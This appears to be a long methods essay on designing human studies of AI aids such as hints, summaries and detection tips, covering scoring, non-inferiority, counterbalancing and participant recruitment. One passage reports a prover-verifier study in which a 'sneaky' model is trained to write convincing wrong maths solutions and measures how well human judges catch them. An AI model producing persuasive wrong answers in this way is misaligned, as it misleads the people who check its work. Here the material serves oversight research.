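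The *linear integrated speed-accuracy score*, or LISAS, adds a time penalty for errors. S_time is the standard deviation of one person's times across problems, and S_error is the standard deviation of that person's errors, counting each error as 1 and each correct answer as 0. In the example, each extra percentage point of errors adds about 0.9 seconds.

The *balanced integration score*, or BIS, puts accuracy and time on a common scale and then subtracts time from accuracy. To scale each measure, it takes a person's average in one condition, subtracts the average over all people and conditions, and divides by the standard deviation of all the per-person, per-condition averages.

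Researchers disagree about whether LISAS or BIS is better at ignoring differences in caution. Vandierendonck (2021), in *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures when Speed-Accuracy Trade-off is Present*, ran simulations and concluded that no combined score could be trusted to do so. Liesefeld and Janczyk then found that his code had calculated BIS from the times of wrong answers and with the wrong standard deviations. They simulated 1,000 experiments in which the two conditions differed only in caution. LISAS gave a significant difference in 85% of them and BIS in 6.7%, close to the 5% expected by chance, so BIS has the better evidence on this point. BIS also detected real differences more often than accuracy or time alone. But the simulated people made decisions in about half a second and did 1,000 of them per condition, which is very different from repairing a few programs.

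BIS has another weakness for choosing between aids, because the weight it implicitly gives to time depends on how much participants happen to vary. With the standard deviations above, 25 seconds count as much as 10 points of accuracy, so a minute counts as much as 24 points and A wins. If the standard deviation for time were 100 seconds instead, a minute would count as much as 6 points and B would win, with the same average results. A developer's choice of hint shouldn't depend on whether the study happened to recruit a few very slow people.

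A *utility* makes the price explicit:

utility = accuracy in percentage points − c × minutes,

where c is the number of points that one minute is worth. B is better if 74 − 1.5c is greater than 70 − c, which means c must be below 8. Suppose a correct repair is worth £25 to a company and a programmer's time costs £1 a minute. A minute then costs as much as 4% of a correct repair, so c = 4 and the company should choose B. If the time costs £3 a minute, c = 12 and it should choose A. Where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, as with a misread dose, the formula should subtract that harm too.

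People may disagree about how many points of accuracy a minute is worth, and the value can differ between users of the same aid. Researchers can therefore also publish the *break-even rate*, which is the accuracy gained divided by the extra time. Here it is 4 points divided by half a minute, or 8 points per minute. B is better for anyone who values a minute at less than 8 points.

The break-even rate, meaning the accuracy gained per extra minute, can be very uncertain, as the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues shows. Without timers, people who saw the AI's recommendation at the start scored 74% in 48 seconds per puzzle, and those who answered first scored 75% in 65 seconds, so the break-even rate is about 3.5 points per minute. With timers, the scores were 72% in 39 seconds and 75% in 56 seconds, which gives about 10.6 points per minute. But each accuracy figure has a standard error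 of two points, so answering first may not have improved accuracy at all, and a break-even rate needs to be reported with a confidence interval.

### A model for very quick decisions

The *drift-diffusion model* uses accuracy and the full spread of response times to separate ability from caution. It treats a decision between two options as a noisy build-up of evidence that continues until it reaches a boundary for one of them. The average speed of the build-up is the *drift rate*. A higher drift rate makes people both faster and more accurate, so an aid that raises it really helps. Caution moves the boundaries further apart, which makes people slower but more accurate. The model also includes any initial leaning towards one option and the time people need to take in the question and press a key.

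When the model fits the task, the benefits are large. Stafford, Pirrone and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models with response time and accuracy*, simulated experiments in which one group had a higher drift rate than the other. Detecting this difference 80% of the time required about 140 people per group using response times alone, 115 using accuracy alone, and 55 using the model. When the groups differed only in caution, response times alone gave a false positive almost every time in large samples. They generated and analysed the data with the same kind of model, so real experiments may benefit less.

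Most tests of aids don't fit the drift diffusion model. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* (Myers, Interian and Moustafa, 2022) explains that researchers developed it for decisions that take less than about 1.5 seconds, though some now use it for decisions of up to three seconds. The model also assumes that people decide in a single step, according to *Age differences in diffusion model parameters*. Repairing a program takes many steps and has far more than two possible outcomes. Even deciding whether a person or an AI wrote a post takes too long if people have to read the post and several tips first. The model could suit a one-word warning that helps people sort images quickly, but a utility is a better choice for hints and summaries.

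### Saving time without losing accuracy

Some aids are meant to save time rather than raise accuracy. A short summary succeeds if people answer as well as they do with a long one and finish sooner. Researchers therefore need evidence that accuracy hasn't fallen by much, and a non-significant difference isn't enough to show that.

*Non-inferiority testing* deals with this by setting a *margin*, the largest acceptable loss of accuracy. With a margin of 5 points, the short summary passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy (short minus long) is above −5 points. Here are three possible results with that margin, using invented numbers.

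| Difference in accuracy (points) | 95% interval | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4 to 2 | No | Yes |
| −1 | −9 to 7 | No | No |
| −2 | −3.5 to −0.5 | Yes | Yes |

In the middle row, the study is too small to rule out a serious loss. In the bottom row, the short summary is almost certainly worse, but by an acceptably small amount. If an aid is meant to save time, the study must also show that it does, so the interval for the time saved should lie entirely above zero, or above the smallest saving worth having.

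The calculus experiment would not pass with a 5-point margin. After adjusting for earlier scores, people who wrote explanations scored 0.8 points higher on the final test than people who didn't (p = 0.842), which implies a 95% interval from about −7 to +9 points. The two methods may be equally good, but the experiment can't rule out a 5-point loss from writing explanations.

The value of time sets an upper limit on the margin. If a summary is expected to save 30 seconds and a minute is worth 8 points of accuracy, the margin can be at most 4 points, because a larger loss would leave people worse off. The margin must also be well below the benefit of having an aid at all. If an ordinary hint raises the share of programs students repair from 52% to 60%, a margin of 8 points would let a useless hint pass.

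Careless participants make non-inferiority easier to show, because people who click at random do equally badly with every aid. An unaided group protects against this. If people do no better with the established aid than without it, the study probably couldn't have detected a worse aid.

Researchers should write down the margin, the weight given to time, the choice of score and the rules for discarding very long times before anyone sees the data. A researcher who has seen an interval from −6 to 2 can find reasons for a margin of 7. In the example of aids A and B, a researcher who prefers B can report accuracy and one who prefers A can report correct answers per minute, and both will be telling the truth. The discarding rules matter because a few people who took a break can change the average time a lot.

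Researchers sometimes need to change their planned measures. *The effect of expertise, target usefulness and image structure on visual search* reports one such change. The researchers had planned to compare experts and novices on accuracy and correct answers per second, but later decided that both were poor measures and used BIS instead. They disclosed the change, gave their reasons, and published the analysis code for the original measures too, so anyone can check whether the change affected the result.

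## Should each person see every condition or only one?

A within-subject study, in which everyone sees every condition, may need only a quarter as many people as a between-subject study. But it can give the wrong answer if an aid changes how people handle later items.

### How many people does a within-subject study save?

Suppose researchers compare selected hints with unselected ones. Let σ² be the variance of people's scores, which measures how widely the scores spread, and assume it is the same for both kinds of hint. In a between-subject study with n people per group, the variance of the estimated difference is

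2σ²/n.

A smaller variance means a more precise estimate. In a within-subject study, N people get both kinds of hint, on different programs, and the researchers average each person's difference in scores. A good programmer tends to do well with either kind, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of the variation in skill. The variance is then

2σ²(1 − ρ)/N,

where ρ is the correlation between people's scores in the two conditions.

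A between-subject study with n people per condition and a within-subject study with N people are equally precise when N = n(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between a person's scores in the two conditions. The between-subject study has 2n people in total, so the within-subject study needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many. If ρ is 0.5, that is a quarter as many, for example 32 people instead of 128. *Why Within-Subject Designs Require Fewer Participants than Between-Subject Designs* (Lakens, 2016) illustrates the effect of ρ with simulated IQ scores that have a standard deviation of 15. The standard deviation of the differences between each person's two scores is about 21 when ρ is 0 and about 2 when ρ is 0.99.

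The formula slightly overstates the advantage of the within-subject study, because each person in that study does twice as much work. Suppose the variance of scores, σ², is 100, half from lasting differences in skill and half from noise, so that ρ is 0.5. If people in the between-subject study also do twice as many programs, the noise variance halves and the total variance falls to 75. The within-subject study then needs a third as many people as the between-subject study, instead of a quarter.

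The correlation may also be lower than 0.5. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, calculated a measure close to ρ for 30 outcomes from published social science experiments and found a median of 0.27. By the simple formula, showing each person every condition would then require a bit over a third as many people as showing each person only one. Scoring people on more items per condition would raise ρ, because their averages would contain less noise.

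The formula also ignores differences between items. A hint may help a lot with one program and not at all with another, and recruiting more people doesn't add programs to the sample. If the benefit has a standard deviation of 12 points across programs (an invented figure) and the study uses 16 programs, the standard error of the average benefit for programs in general can't fall below 12/√16 = 3 points. *Power contours* (2019) makes the general point that the number of items and the variation between them limit a study's power even with infinitely many participants.

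Finally, the formula assumes that doing one condition doesn't affect how people do in the next.

### Practice, fatigue and guessing the hypothesis

If everyone gets the conditions in the same order, researchers can't separate the effect of the aids from practice or fatigue.

In a pilot for their prover-verifier study, Kirchner and colleagues tested whether a model's maths solutions became easier or harder for people to check over successive rounds of training. Ten paid judges had one minute per solution. They judged the solutions in the order of the training rounds, over the course of a month, so by the later rounds they had much more experience of the task and may also have been tired of it. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results.

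In the pilot, people became less accurate at judging solutions from the "sneaky" role, which is trained to write convincing wrong answers. The researchers believe the mistakes became subtler, but everyone saw the rounds in the same order, so fatigue could have produced the same decline. If people were instead improving with practice, the model's training had a larger effect than the one measured. Adding more people wouldn't have separated these explanations, because they would have seen the same order too. The paper's abstract reports the decline without mentioning this flaw, so readers could easily give it too much weight.

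The pilot also tested solutions from a model rewarded only for convincing the verifier. People did not get significantly better at judging these over the rounds, but fatigue could have hidden an improvement.

The later study had a much better design. Kirchner and colleagues randomly assigned solutions from every stage of training to 75 trainers. They limited each person to four hours of work and gave no feedback on whether the judgements were right. Trainers could still learn or tire, but this would affect solutions from every stage about equally.

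Randomising the order does less to stop participants from guessing the hypothesis. Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, gives the example of workers who notice that the lighting keeps changing and respond to what they think the researcher expects. A student who gets a concise hint followed by a rambling one may work out that the study compares hints, and try harder with the one that looks better. Greenwald suggests also varying other things to distract participants from the real comparison. In a hint study, researchers could vary the topic and difficulty of the programs, as long as each condition has the same mix.

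### Why counterbalancing doesn't always remove carryover

The most serious problem with showing each person every condition is carryover. A student who learns from one hint that Python functions can change the lists they receive may spot the same bug in the next program, whatever hint comes with it.

Carryover can also be harmful. In the first version of Liu and colleagues' experiment, people who had lost access to GPT-5 skipped 20% of the final fraction problems, while the control group skipped 11%. In the better-controlled second version, they skipped 10% and the control group skipped 7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

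In other tasks, using an AI assistant may have no effect on later work without it, or may help slightly. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, had 1,174 adults in Argentina write a reply to a fictional boss about a business problem, with or without an AI assistant. Everyone then answered questions about the problem without the assistant. Among people with less education, those who had used the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. The gain among more educated people was smaller and not statistically significant. Because the questions were about the same problem, the result doesn't show that people would do better on a new one.

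Researchers often try to deal with such effects by *counterbalancing*, in which half the participants get the conditions in one order and half in the other. This works for practice effects if practice helps both halves equally, but not if only one condition has a lasting effect.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Students repair 60% of programs with unselected hints and 66% with selected ones, so the true benefit is 6 points. Practice raises everyone's repair rate by 3 points in the second block of programs. Students also learn a strategy from selected hints that raises their repair rate by 4 points in the next block, but they learn nothing from unselected hints.

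| Order | First block (%) | Second block (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected, then unselected | 66 | 60 + 3 + 4 = 67 |
| Unselected, then selected | 60 | 66 + 3 = 69 |

Selected hints average 67.5% and unselected hints 63.5%, so the measured benefit is 4 points instead of 6. The effect of practice cancels out, but the strategy shrinks the measured benefit because it only helps people who have moved on to unselected hints.

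If selected hints gave away answers and made students try less hard afterwards, the error would go the other way. If they lowered scores in the next block by 4 points instead of raising them, the measured benefit would be 8 points, and part of that would come from the harm to students' later work.

Liu and Zhang show that the measured effect in such a study is

true effect + δ/2.

Here δ is the average carryover from the comparison condition minus the average carryover from the condition being tested. In the table, δ is 0 − 4 = −4, which gives 6 − 2 = 4. Equal carryover in both directions does not bias the estimate. If carryover is unequal, recruiting more people narrows the confidence interval but does not remove the bias.

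Liu and Zhang advise against testing for unequal carryover and combining the blocks if the test finds none, because the test is weak. In their example survey experiment, a study large enough to detect a treatment effect of 0.20 scale points could only detect a carryover difference of 0.34 points or more. They calculated that, under this procedure, a supposed 95% interval would contain the true effect 92.4% of the time if carryover did not differ, but as little as 43.3% of the time if it differed by 0.19 points.

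They recommend explaining in advance why carryover should be about equal, and then reporting how unequal it would have to be to change the conclusion. A significant result stops being significant if δ is at least

2 × (1 − 1.96/|t|) × the measured effect,

where t is the measured effect divided by its standard error. For a measured benefit of 8 points with a standard error of 2, δ would have to be about 8 points. The first block is also a valid between-subject study by itself, since nobody has seen another condition yet.

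Researchers disagree about how much carryover matters. Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, advise against using these designs to estimate an average effect unless practical constraints require it, because nobody can verify beforehand that carryover will cancel out. Liu and Zhang are more positive. In eight papers with significant results, the estimated carryover difference averaged 35% of the measured effect, and it would have had to average 117% to overturn the results. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2026), in *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, reran six classic political science experiments with 13,163 Americans and found that measuring people repeatedly shrank the effects, by roughly a fifth according to Liu and Zhang. That may be tolerable in a survey about welfare spending, but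 carryover could easily be larger with hints, because they are often supposed to teach people something.

A long break between conditions helps only if the effect of the earlier condition wears off, as it does when a drug leaves the body. A student who learns how Python lists work may still remember a week later.

Mixing the two kinds of hint at random within one long session is more useful. The chance that the previous hint was a selected one is then almost the same whichever kind comes next, so a general improvement in skill helps both conditions about equally. But the comparison leaves out what students learn from the hints, which may be the main benefit of a selected hint. If students learn so much from the selected hints that they no longer need any, the two kinds will look equally good.

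### Rotating conditions over items

Nobody should get the same item twice, because a student may remember how they repaired the program the first time. Researchers therefore compare conditions on the same items by giving different people different versions. With four programs and two kinds of hint, two *counterbalanced lists* are enough, where each program appears with one kind of hint in the first list and the other kind in the second.

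| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Program 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List A | Selected | Unselected | Selected | Unselected |
| List B | Unselected | Selected | Unselected | Selected |

The experimenter randomly assigns equal numbers of students to each list. If programs 1 and 3 happen to be easy, they favor selected hints on list A and unselected hints by the same amount on list B. Each student should also get the programs in a new random order. Otherwise program 4 would always come last, when students are most tired, and students might notice that the two kinds of hint alternate.

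More conditions require more lists. *STRUCTURALCOST* (2026), a study of how people read difficult sentences, used six lists built from 60 sets of related sentences. Each person read one sentence from each set, and the condition rotated from list to list.

*Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) also rotated the order. Each of its 122 participants saw four versions of an explanation, one for each of four situations. The study used 16 schedules, which combined four ways of matching versions to situations with four orders. These schedules spread the versions evenly across situations and positions but did not balance every possible sequence of versions. Participants got no feedback on their answers, which probably reduced how much they learned during the study.

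Very similar items cause the same problem as repeated items, but in a milder form. The 24 maps in the treasure hunt by Zhou and colleagues came in 12 pairs, with only small differences between the two maps in each. The study used counterbalanced lists, but someone who found the treasure quickly on one map might still have remembered the route when they saw the other map in the pair. If good messages make routes easier to remember, this would slightly shrink the measured difference between good and bad messages. Giving each person only one map from each pair would avoid the problem.

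### One condition, many items

A useful compromise is to keep each person in one condition but give them many items. This prevents carryover between conditions, and people can't guess the hypothesis by comparing conditions. Several scores per person also reduce noise. In the earlier example with a variance of 100, extra items could reduce the variance to 50 but no further, because the remaining 50 comes from differences in skill. After a while, recruiting more people helps more than giving everyone more items.

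Shu and colleagues used this design for their tips on spotting AI-written posts. Each person saw tips from only one generator and judged about 11 posts. Those 11 decisions are not as informative as decisions by 11 different people, because someone who is good at the task will tend to get most of them right. Some posts are also easier than others. The researchers took account of both with a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for differences between people and between items at the same time:

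ln(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β_condition + β_AI × y + β_condition×AI × y + β_trial × t + u_participant + u_text.

P is the probability that a person judges a post correctly. The left side is the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, which is zero when P is 50%. The variable y is 1 if an AI wrote the post and 0 if a human did, and t is the post's position in the person's sequence, minus the average position.

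The estimates below compare tips trained on human decisions, which are the starting point, with tips trained on a model's decisions.

| Term | What it represents | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Human-written post, tips trained on human decisions | 0.688 |
| β_condition | Change on human-written posts if the tips were trained on a model's decisions instead | −0.206 |
| β_AI | Change if an AI wrote the post, with tips trained on human decisions | −0.253 |
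| β_condition×AI | Extra change if an AI wrote the post and the tips were trained on a model's decisions | −0.301 |
| β_trial | Change for each further post a person judges | 0.009 |
| u_participant | How much better or worse this person is than a typical one | Differs by person |
| u_text | How much easier or harder this post is than a typical one | Differs by post |

To turn log-odds x back into a probability, calculate 1/(1 + e^(−x)). For a typical person judging a typical human-written post with tips trained on human decisions, x is 0.688 and the probability is 66.6%. For an AI-written post with tips trained on a model's decisions, x is

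0.688 − 0.206 − 0.253 − 0.301 = −0.072,

which gives 48.2%.

The condition term, −0.206, is the difference between the two kinds of tips for human-written posts only, and it is not significant. Averaged over both kinds of post, the difference is −0.206 + ½ × (−0.301), or about −0.357, which is significant (p = 0.001). Someone who looked only at the condition term would wrongly conclude that the two kinds of tips might be equally good.

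The trial term accounts for practice. Judging ten more posts adds 0.09 to the log-odds, or about two percentage points. This effect is set to be the same in every condition, so the model can't show whether people learned more from one generator's tips than from another's. Adding a term for condition multiplied by trial number would test that.

The last two terms are *random effects*. The model assumes that differences between people and differences between posts each follow their own bell curve around zero. Without the participant term, the regression would treat a person's 11 decisions as independent and probably give confidence intervals that are too narrow. The text term matters for a similar reason. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that researchers need a random effect for items (here, the posts) to apply their findings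 to new items.

The model is missing a random effect for each combination of post and condition. Each generator probably wrote unusually good tips for some posts and poor ones for others, but u_text has the same value for a post in all four conditions. If the quality of the tips varied a lot, the published intervals are too narrow. In a within-subject study, the model should also let the benefit of an aid differ from person to person.

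### Choosing a design

The choice depends on whether seeing the aid for one item would change how well someone does on the next. A summary of one court ruling is unlikely to help anyone answer questions about a different ruling, so each person can read both selected and unselected summaries. The same is true of the treasure hunt, because a message about one map is of little use on another unless the maps are nearly identical.

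People who see programming hints or tips for spotting AI writing can apply what they learn to later items, so each person should stay in one condition and do many items. This is also closer to real use, where a student would normally get hints from the same system throughout a course. If the aid might teach people something, the unaided group should also be made up of separate people.

Researchers who aren't sure whether an aid's effect carries over to later items can run a small pilot in which everyone finishes with new items and no aid. But a pilot can easily miss a modest lasting effect, so finding no difference is only weak evidence that there is no carryover. A between-subject design is appropriate if an aid could plausibly teach something lasting, and a within-subject design is appropriate if its effect should end with the item.

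## Who should take part?

Participants should be people who would use the aid in real life. A hint for first-year programming students should not be tested on professional developers, who would repair most of the programs without it, or on people who have never written code, who might fail regardless of the hint.

Recruiting from an online site such as Prolific is quicker, and it works well enough for some aids. For example, almost any adult could receive a hospital discharge summary, though real patients tend to be older and more worried than online participants. Researchers can also screen for the right background. Chen (2026) recruited Prolific participants who were proficient in algebra but had no background in advanced calculus for the experiment on calculus practice in *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?*

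Online participants are unusually experienced at taking part in studies, and screening doesn't fix this. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) obtained the Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. Between December 2022 and February 2026 they made 712,930 submissions, about 1,750 each. Someone with that much practice may get through a page of instructions far more easily than a patient would.

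### Why a good aid for beginners may not suit experts

Guidance that helps beginners can be useless or harmful to experts, a pattern called the *expertise reversal effect*. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) explains it by the limits of working memory. A beginner without guidance has to search for a solution by trial and error, which takes up most of their attention, so step-by-step instructions help a lot. An expert already knows the steps, and checking the instructions against that knowledge takes attention away from the problem.

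Psychologists predicted the effect from research on diagrams with explanatory text. They expected that putting the text inside the diagram would help beginners, who would no longer have to match the two, but that people who already understood the diagram would do better without the text. *The expertise reversal effect* (Sweller, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) reviewed the early experiments and found strong evidence that techniques which work very well for inexperienced learners can backfire with experienced ones. According to *Beyond linear regression* (Edelsbrunner, Tetzlaff and colleagues, 2025), this is perhaps the only finding about who benefits from which kind of teaching that tends to generalise across subjects, age groups and learning outcomes.

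That research compared more guidance with less, not selected aids with random ones, so it doesn't show whether selection will help beginners or experts more. Beginners should gain more if selection produces long, complete explanations, but experts should gain more if a knowledgeable reader model selects terse hints that skip steps.

Either way, the average benefit depends on who takes part:

average benefit = w × benefit for beginners + (1 − w) × benefit for experts,

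where w is the share of beginners. Suppose selected hints raise beginners' repair rate by 10 points and lower experts' by 3 (invented numbers). A study with equal numbers of each finds a benefit of 3.5 points. If nine in ten real users are experts, the same hints do harm, with an average change of −1.7 points. A study that reports the two benefits separately lets each developer put in their own value of w.

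### Tutors and non-tutors with AI advice

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) examined how experience affects the use of AI advice by comparing 47 trained tutors with 48 Prolific participants who were not tutors. Both groups studied guidelines on praising students effectively, for example by mentioning their effort instead of just writing "good job", and then judged whether tutors' messages followed the guidelines.

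Each person judged 20 messages without help and 20 with each of four kinds of advice from GPT-4: a verdict by itself, or a verdict with written reasoning, highlighted phrases or both. The researchers arranged for the AI to be wrong on 4 of every 20 messages. The figures below for people with AI are averages over the four kinds of advice.

| Accuracy (%) | Tutors alone | Tutors with AI | Non-tutors alone | Non-tutors with AI |
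|---|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 69.6 | 71.6 | 71.4 | 75.5 |
| AI right (16 of 20) | 74.9 | 81.9 | 77.7 | 89.2 |
| AI wrong (4 of 20) | 48.4 | 30.5 | 46.4 | 20.4 |

Non-tutors followed the AI's advice more closely than tutors did, which helped them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Overall, non-tutors gained about 4 points from the advice and tutors gained 2. Chen, Li and colleagues describe this as experts missing out because they override good advice.

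Non-tutors may gain more from advice than tutors do, but the study doesn't establish this. The difference between the two gains is not significant (p = 0.341), and the published statistics imply a 95% interval for it of roughly −2 to +6 points. Non-tutors did significantly better than tutors with some kinds of advice, and the difference without advice was not significant, but this doesn't test whether non-tutors gained more. Chen's later summary gives p = 0.021 for novices outperforming experts when AI was present. In the published paper, that figure compares the groups over all conditions, including the one without AI.

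The result also depends on the AI error rate the researchers chose. With the accuracies in the table, non-tutors would do worse than tutors if the AI were wrong more than about 36% of the time.

A more basic problem is that the tutors were no better at this task. They scored 69.6% alone, and a person who called every message effective would have scored 65%. They were also much younger, averaging 22 years old against 39. So the study compares people who differ in job and age, not in how well they judge praise. Kalyuga defines expertise as the ability to perform fluently in a specific class of tasks, and by that definition the study may have had no expert group.

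### Measuring skill and testing who benefits

Researchers should measure participants' skill with a short test of the task itself before anyone sees an aid. For programming hints, asking participants to fix five or six buggy programs without hints would be enough. If that takes too long, researchers could show them half-finished repairs and ask for the next step, since experts can usually skip intermediate steps.

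Researchers can also use the pre-test scores for *stratified random assignment*. They sort people into bands, such as low, middle and high scorers, and randomise within each band. For example, of every four people who join a band, they could randomly assign two to selected hints and two to unselected hints. Each condition then gets almost the same mix of skill, and the researchers can adjust for any remaining differences in the analysis.

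Finding out whether beginners and experts benefit differently takes far more people than estimating an average benefit. Suppose N people, half beginners and half experts, are split equally between two kinds of hint, making four equal groups, and scores within each group have variance σ². The estimated average benefit then has a variance of 4σ²/N. The estimated difference between the beginners' benefit and the experts' benefit, called the *interaction*, has a variance of 16σ²/N. Detecting an interaction as large as the average benefit therefore takes four times as many people, and detecting one half that size takes 16 times as many. Edelsbrunner and colleagues repeat an old warning that such tests generally need more than 100 learners in each condition, over twice as many as either group in the tutor study had.

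They also warn that ceiling effects can create a false interaction or hide a real one. If experts already repair nearly every program, only beginners will seem to benefit. The programs need to be hard enough for the strongest participants but still within reach of the weakest. A team that can't afford enough people for this test is better off recruiting only its main audience.

### Matching the reader model to the audience

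The same items should be hard for the reader model and the audience. In the experiment on spotting AI-written posts, the model was right far more often than people were, and tips trained on its decisions helped people less than tips trained on people's decisions.

Prompting a strong model to act like a weaker person doesn't work reliably. In the chess experiments by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 switched to the recommended move after advice 72% of the time but was poor at predicting real players' moves. Maia2, a model trained on human games to predict moves at a given skill level, predicted about twice as many real moves as GPT-5.4. It can't take advice as input, however, and chose the recommended move only 27% of the time. A third model, trained on players' records, did best at both predicting real moves and choosing the recommended move. The researchers found the same for maths students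 and learners of English.

Such training takes a lot of data. The chess simulator learned from 100,000 records of other players and then 1,000 from each player it imitated. There were far fewer records for English learners and maths students, about 73 and 153 per person.

A cheaper option is to use a smaller model as the reader. Kirchner and colleagues chose small verifiers partly as stand-ins for people, with some success. But a small model may fail for different reasons than a beginner would.

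As a check, researchers can run the reader on the pre-test without aids and compare its results with people's, item by item and separately for each skill band. Matching the average isn't enough. Suppose students and the reader each repair five of ten programs, but not the same five. The reader will then favour hints about bugs that students can already fix.

### Careless participants and exclusions

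A practice round teaches people how the task works, so that confusion about the buttons isn't mistaken for the effect of a bad hint. It should be the same for everyone and contain none of the aids under test. Researchers can turn away people who fail it without biasing the comparison, provided they do so before random assignment. A bonus for correct answers gives people a reason to try.

*Attention checks* are questions that anyone who is reading will get right, such as an instruction to pick the third option. They are riskier after people have been assigned to a condition, because the aid can change who passes. In an invented example, each condition has 80 careful people, who repair 70% of programs, and 20 hasty people, who repair 30%. The selected hints are longer but no better than the unselected ones, so they don't change these rates. When a check appears below the hint, 15 of the hasty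 people miss it with a long selected hint and 5 miss it with a short unselected one.

| | Selected hints: repaired (%) | Unselected hints: repaired (%) | Apparent benefit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 62.0 | 62.0 | 0 |
| Only people who passed the check | 67.6 | 63.7 | about 4 |

The entire benefit in the bottom row comes from removing more hasty people from one group than from the other. The exclusions in Liu and colleagues' first fractions experiment probably caused the same kind of bias.

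The main analysis should include everyone in the condition they were randomly assigned to, and a second analysis can apply the exclusion rules. If the results differ, readers need to know how many people each rule removed from each group. Researchers should set the rules before collecting data, including what counts as a failed check and how to handle people who leave early.

Rules for excluding extreme times can remove more people than expected. In the tutor study, the researchers dropped unusually long times because some participants had left the task. The published statistics imply that only 58 of the 95 participants were included when the researchers compared times across explanation types. Some of the people left out may have been reading carefully.

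### Participants who use AI without saying so

Passing an attention check no longer shows that a person did the work. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) distinguishes participants who consult a language model for parts of a task from those who hand the whole study to an AI agent. Either kind of participant can ruin a test of hints, because a chatbot can fix most beginners' programs in seconds.

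The best evidence on how often this happens is fairly reassuring. Sehgal and colleagues matched people's Prolific records with their donated ChatGPT histories and found that ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used it for a submission at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true share of AI-assisted submissions could be higher, because most of the workers also used other AI services, which the researchers couldn't see.

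Other estimates of AI use range from under 1% to over 80%. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026) describes three Prolific studies from mid-2025 with 928 participants. About 9% pasted their answers or typed too few characters to have written them, which suggests help from AI or another person. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a privacy survey the same summer and suspected AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific but over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 recruitment companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific funded that study and built the detector, but the gap between companies is large enough to take seriously.

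A study of hints should probably expect a rate of AI use above 1%. Sehgal and colleagues found AI use more often in longer and better-paid studies, and about half of the AI-assisted submissions involved knowledge or reasoning. A generous bonus for correct answers could increase AI use further.

The effect on the results depends on which group uses AI more. Let h₁ be people's own accuracy with the aid, h₀ their accuracy without it, and q the accuracy of people who let an AI answer. If a share a₁ of the aided group and a₀ of the unaided group use AI, the measured benefit is

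[(1 − a₁)h₁ + a₁q] − [(1 − a₀)h₀ + a₀q].

If the same share of each group uses AI, this simplifies to (1 − a)(h₁ − h₀), so the measured benefit shrinks in proportion to AI use. In the earlier invented example, students repair 52% of programs unaided and 61% with selected hints. Suppose AI users repair 95%. If 10% of each group use AI, the measured benefit is 8.1 points instead of 9. But people without a hint have more reason to look for help elsewhere. If 15% of them use AI and only 5% of the aided group do, the measured benefit falls to about 4.3 points, less than half its true size.

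Comparing selected with unselected hints is safer because everyone has a hint. But a student with a useless hint may still turn to a chatbot, which would hide some of the benefit of selection.

Removing suspected AI users may not fix this. If the weakest students in the unaided group are the most likely to cheat, removing them leaves a stronger group and shrinks the measured benefit again. An analysis of all participants still belongs in the results.

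### What monitoring and supervision can fix

Asking people not to use AI is easy. Xu and Malkin suspected none of the 50 Prolific participants who got this request of using AI, though AI use on Prolific was already too low for this to prove much. Data quality got worse when they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk. People also have little financial reason to comply. In all 60 cases where Sehgal and colleagues could confirm that a study had banned AI and see a payment decision, the workers were paid anyway.

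If participants agree, software can record their keystrokes, pasted text and switches between browser tabs. This catches someone who pastes in a complete repair, but not someone who reads the answer off a phone and types it. It is also of little use for multiple-choice questions. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) reports that AI use also shows in patterns across all of a person's answers, which could help where no single answer looks suspicious.

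Supervised sessions, in a classroom or over a shared screen, are better protection. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) rates supervised studies, and those that verify participants' identity, as lower risk. But supervision also changes how people work. In an in-person pilot with 88 students, Xu and Malkin did not see some habits that are common online, such as browsing other websites. A hint might therefore look better in a supervised room than at home, where students are more distracted. Supervision is usually still worth it for a study with an unaided group.

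Supervision can't help with people who refuse to take part. METR (2026) tried to repeat its trial of AI coding tools with 57 experienced developers, again choosing at random whether they could use AI on each task. More developers than before declined to join because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks from the trial for the same reason, and one participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

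AI cut task times by an estimated 18% for developers from the original trial and 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR believes the true benefit is probably larger, because the missing people and tasks are the ones AI helps most. METR also lowered the pay for the new trial, which probably put some people off.

Giving everyone the same tasks in a short session would at least stop people from choosing what to submit. Researchers can also let the unaided group use their usual tools, and record which ones they use. That measures how much a hint adds for someone who already has a chatbot, which may be what a developer most needs to know.

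## How many people are needed, and can model data reduce the number?

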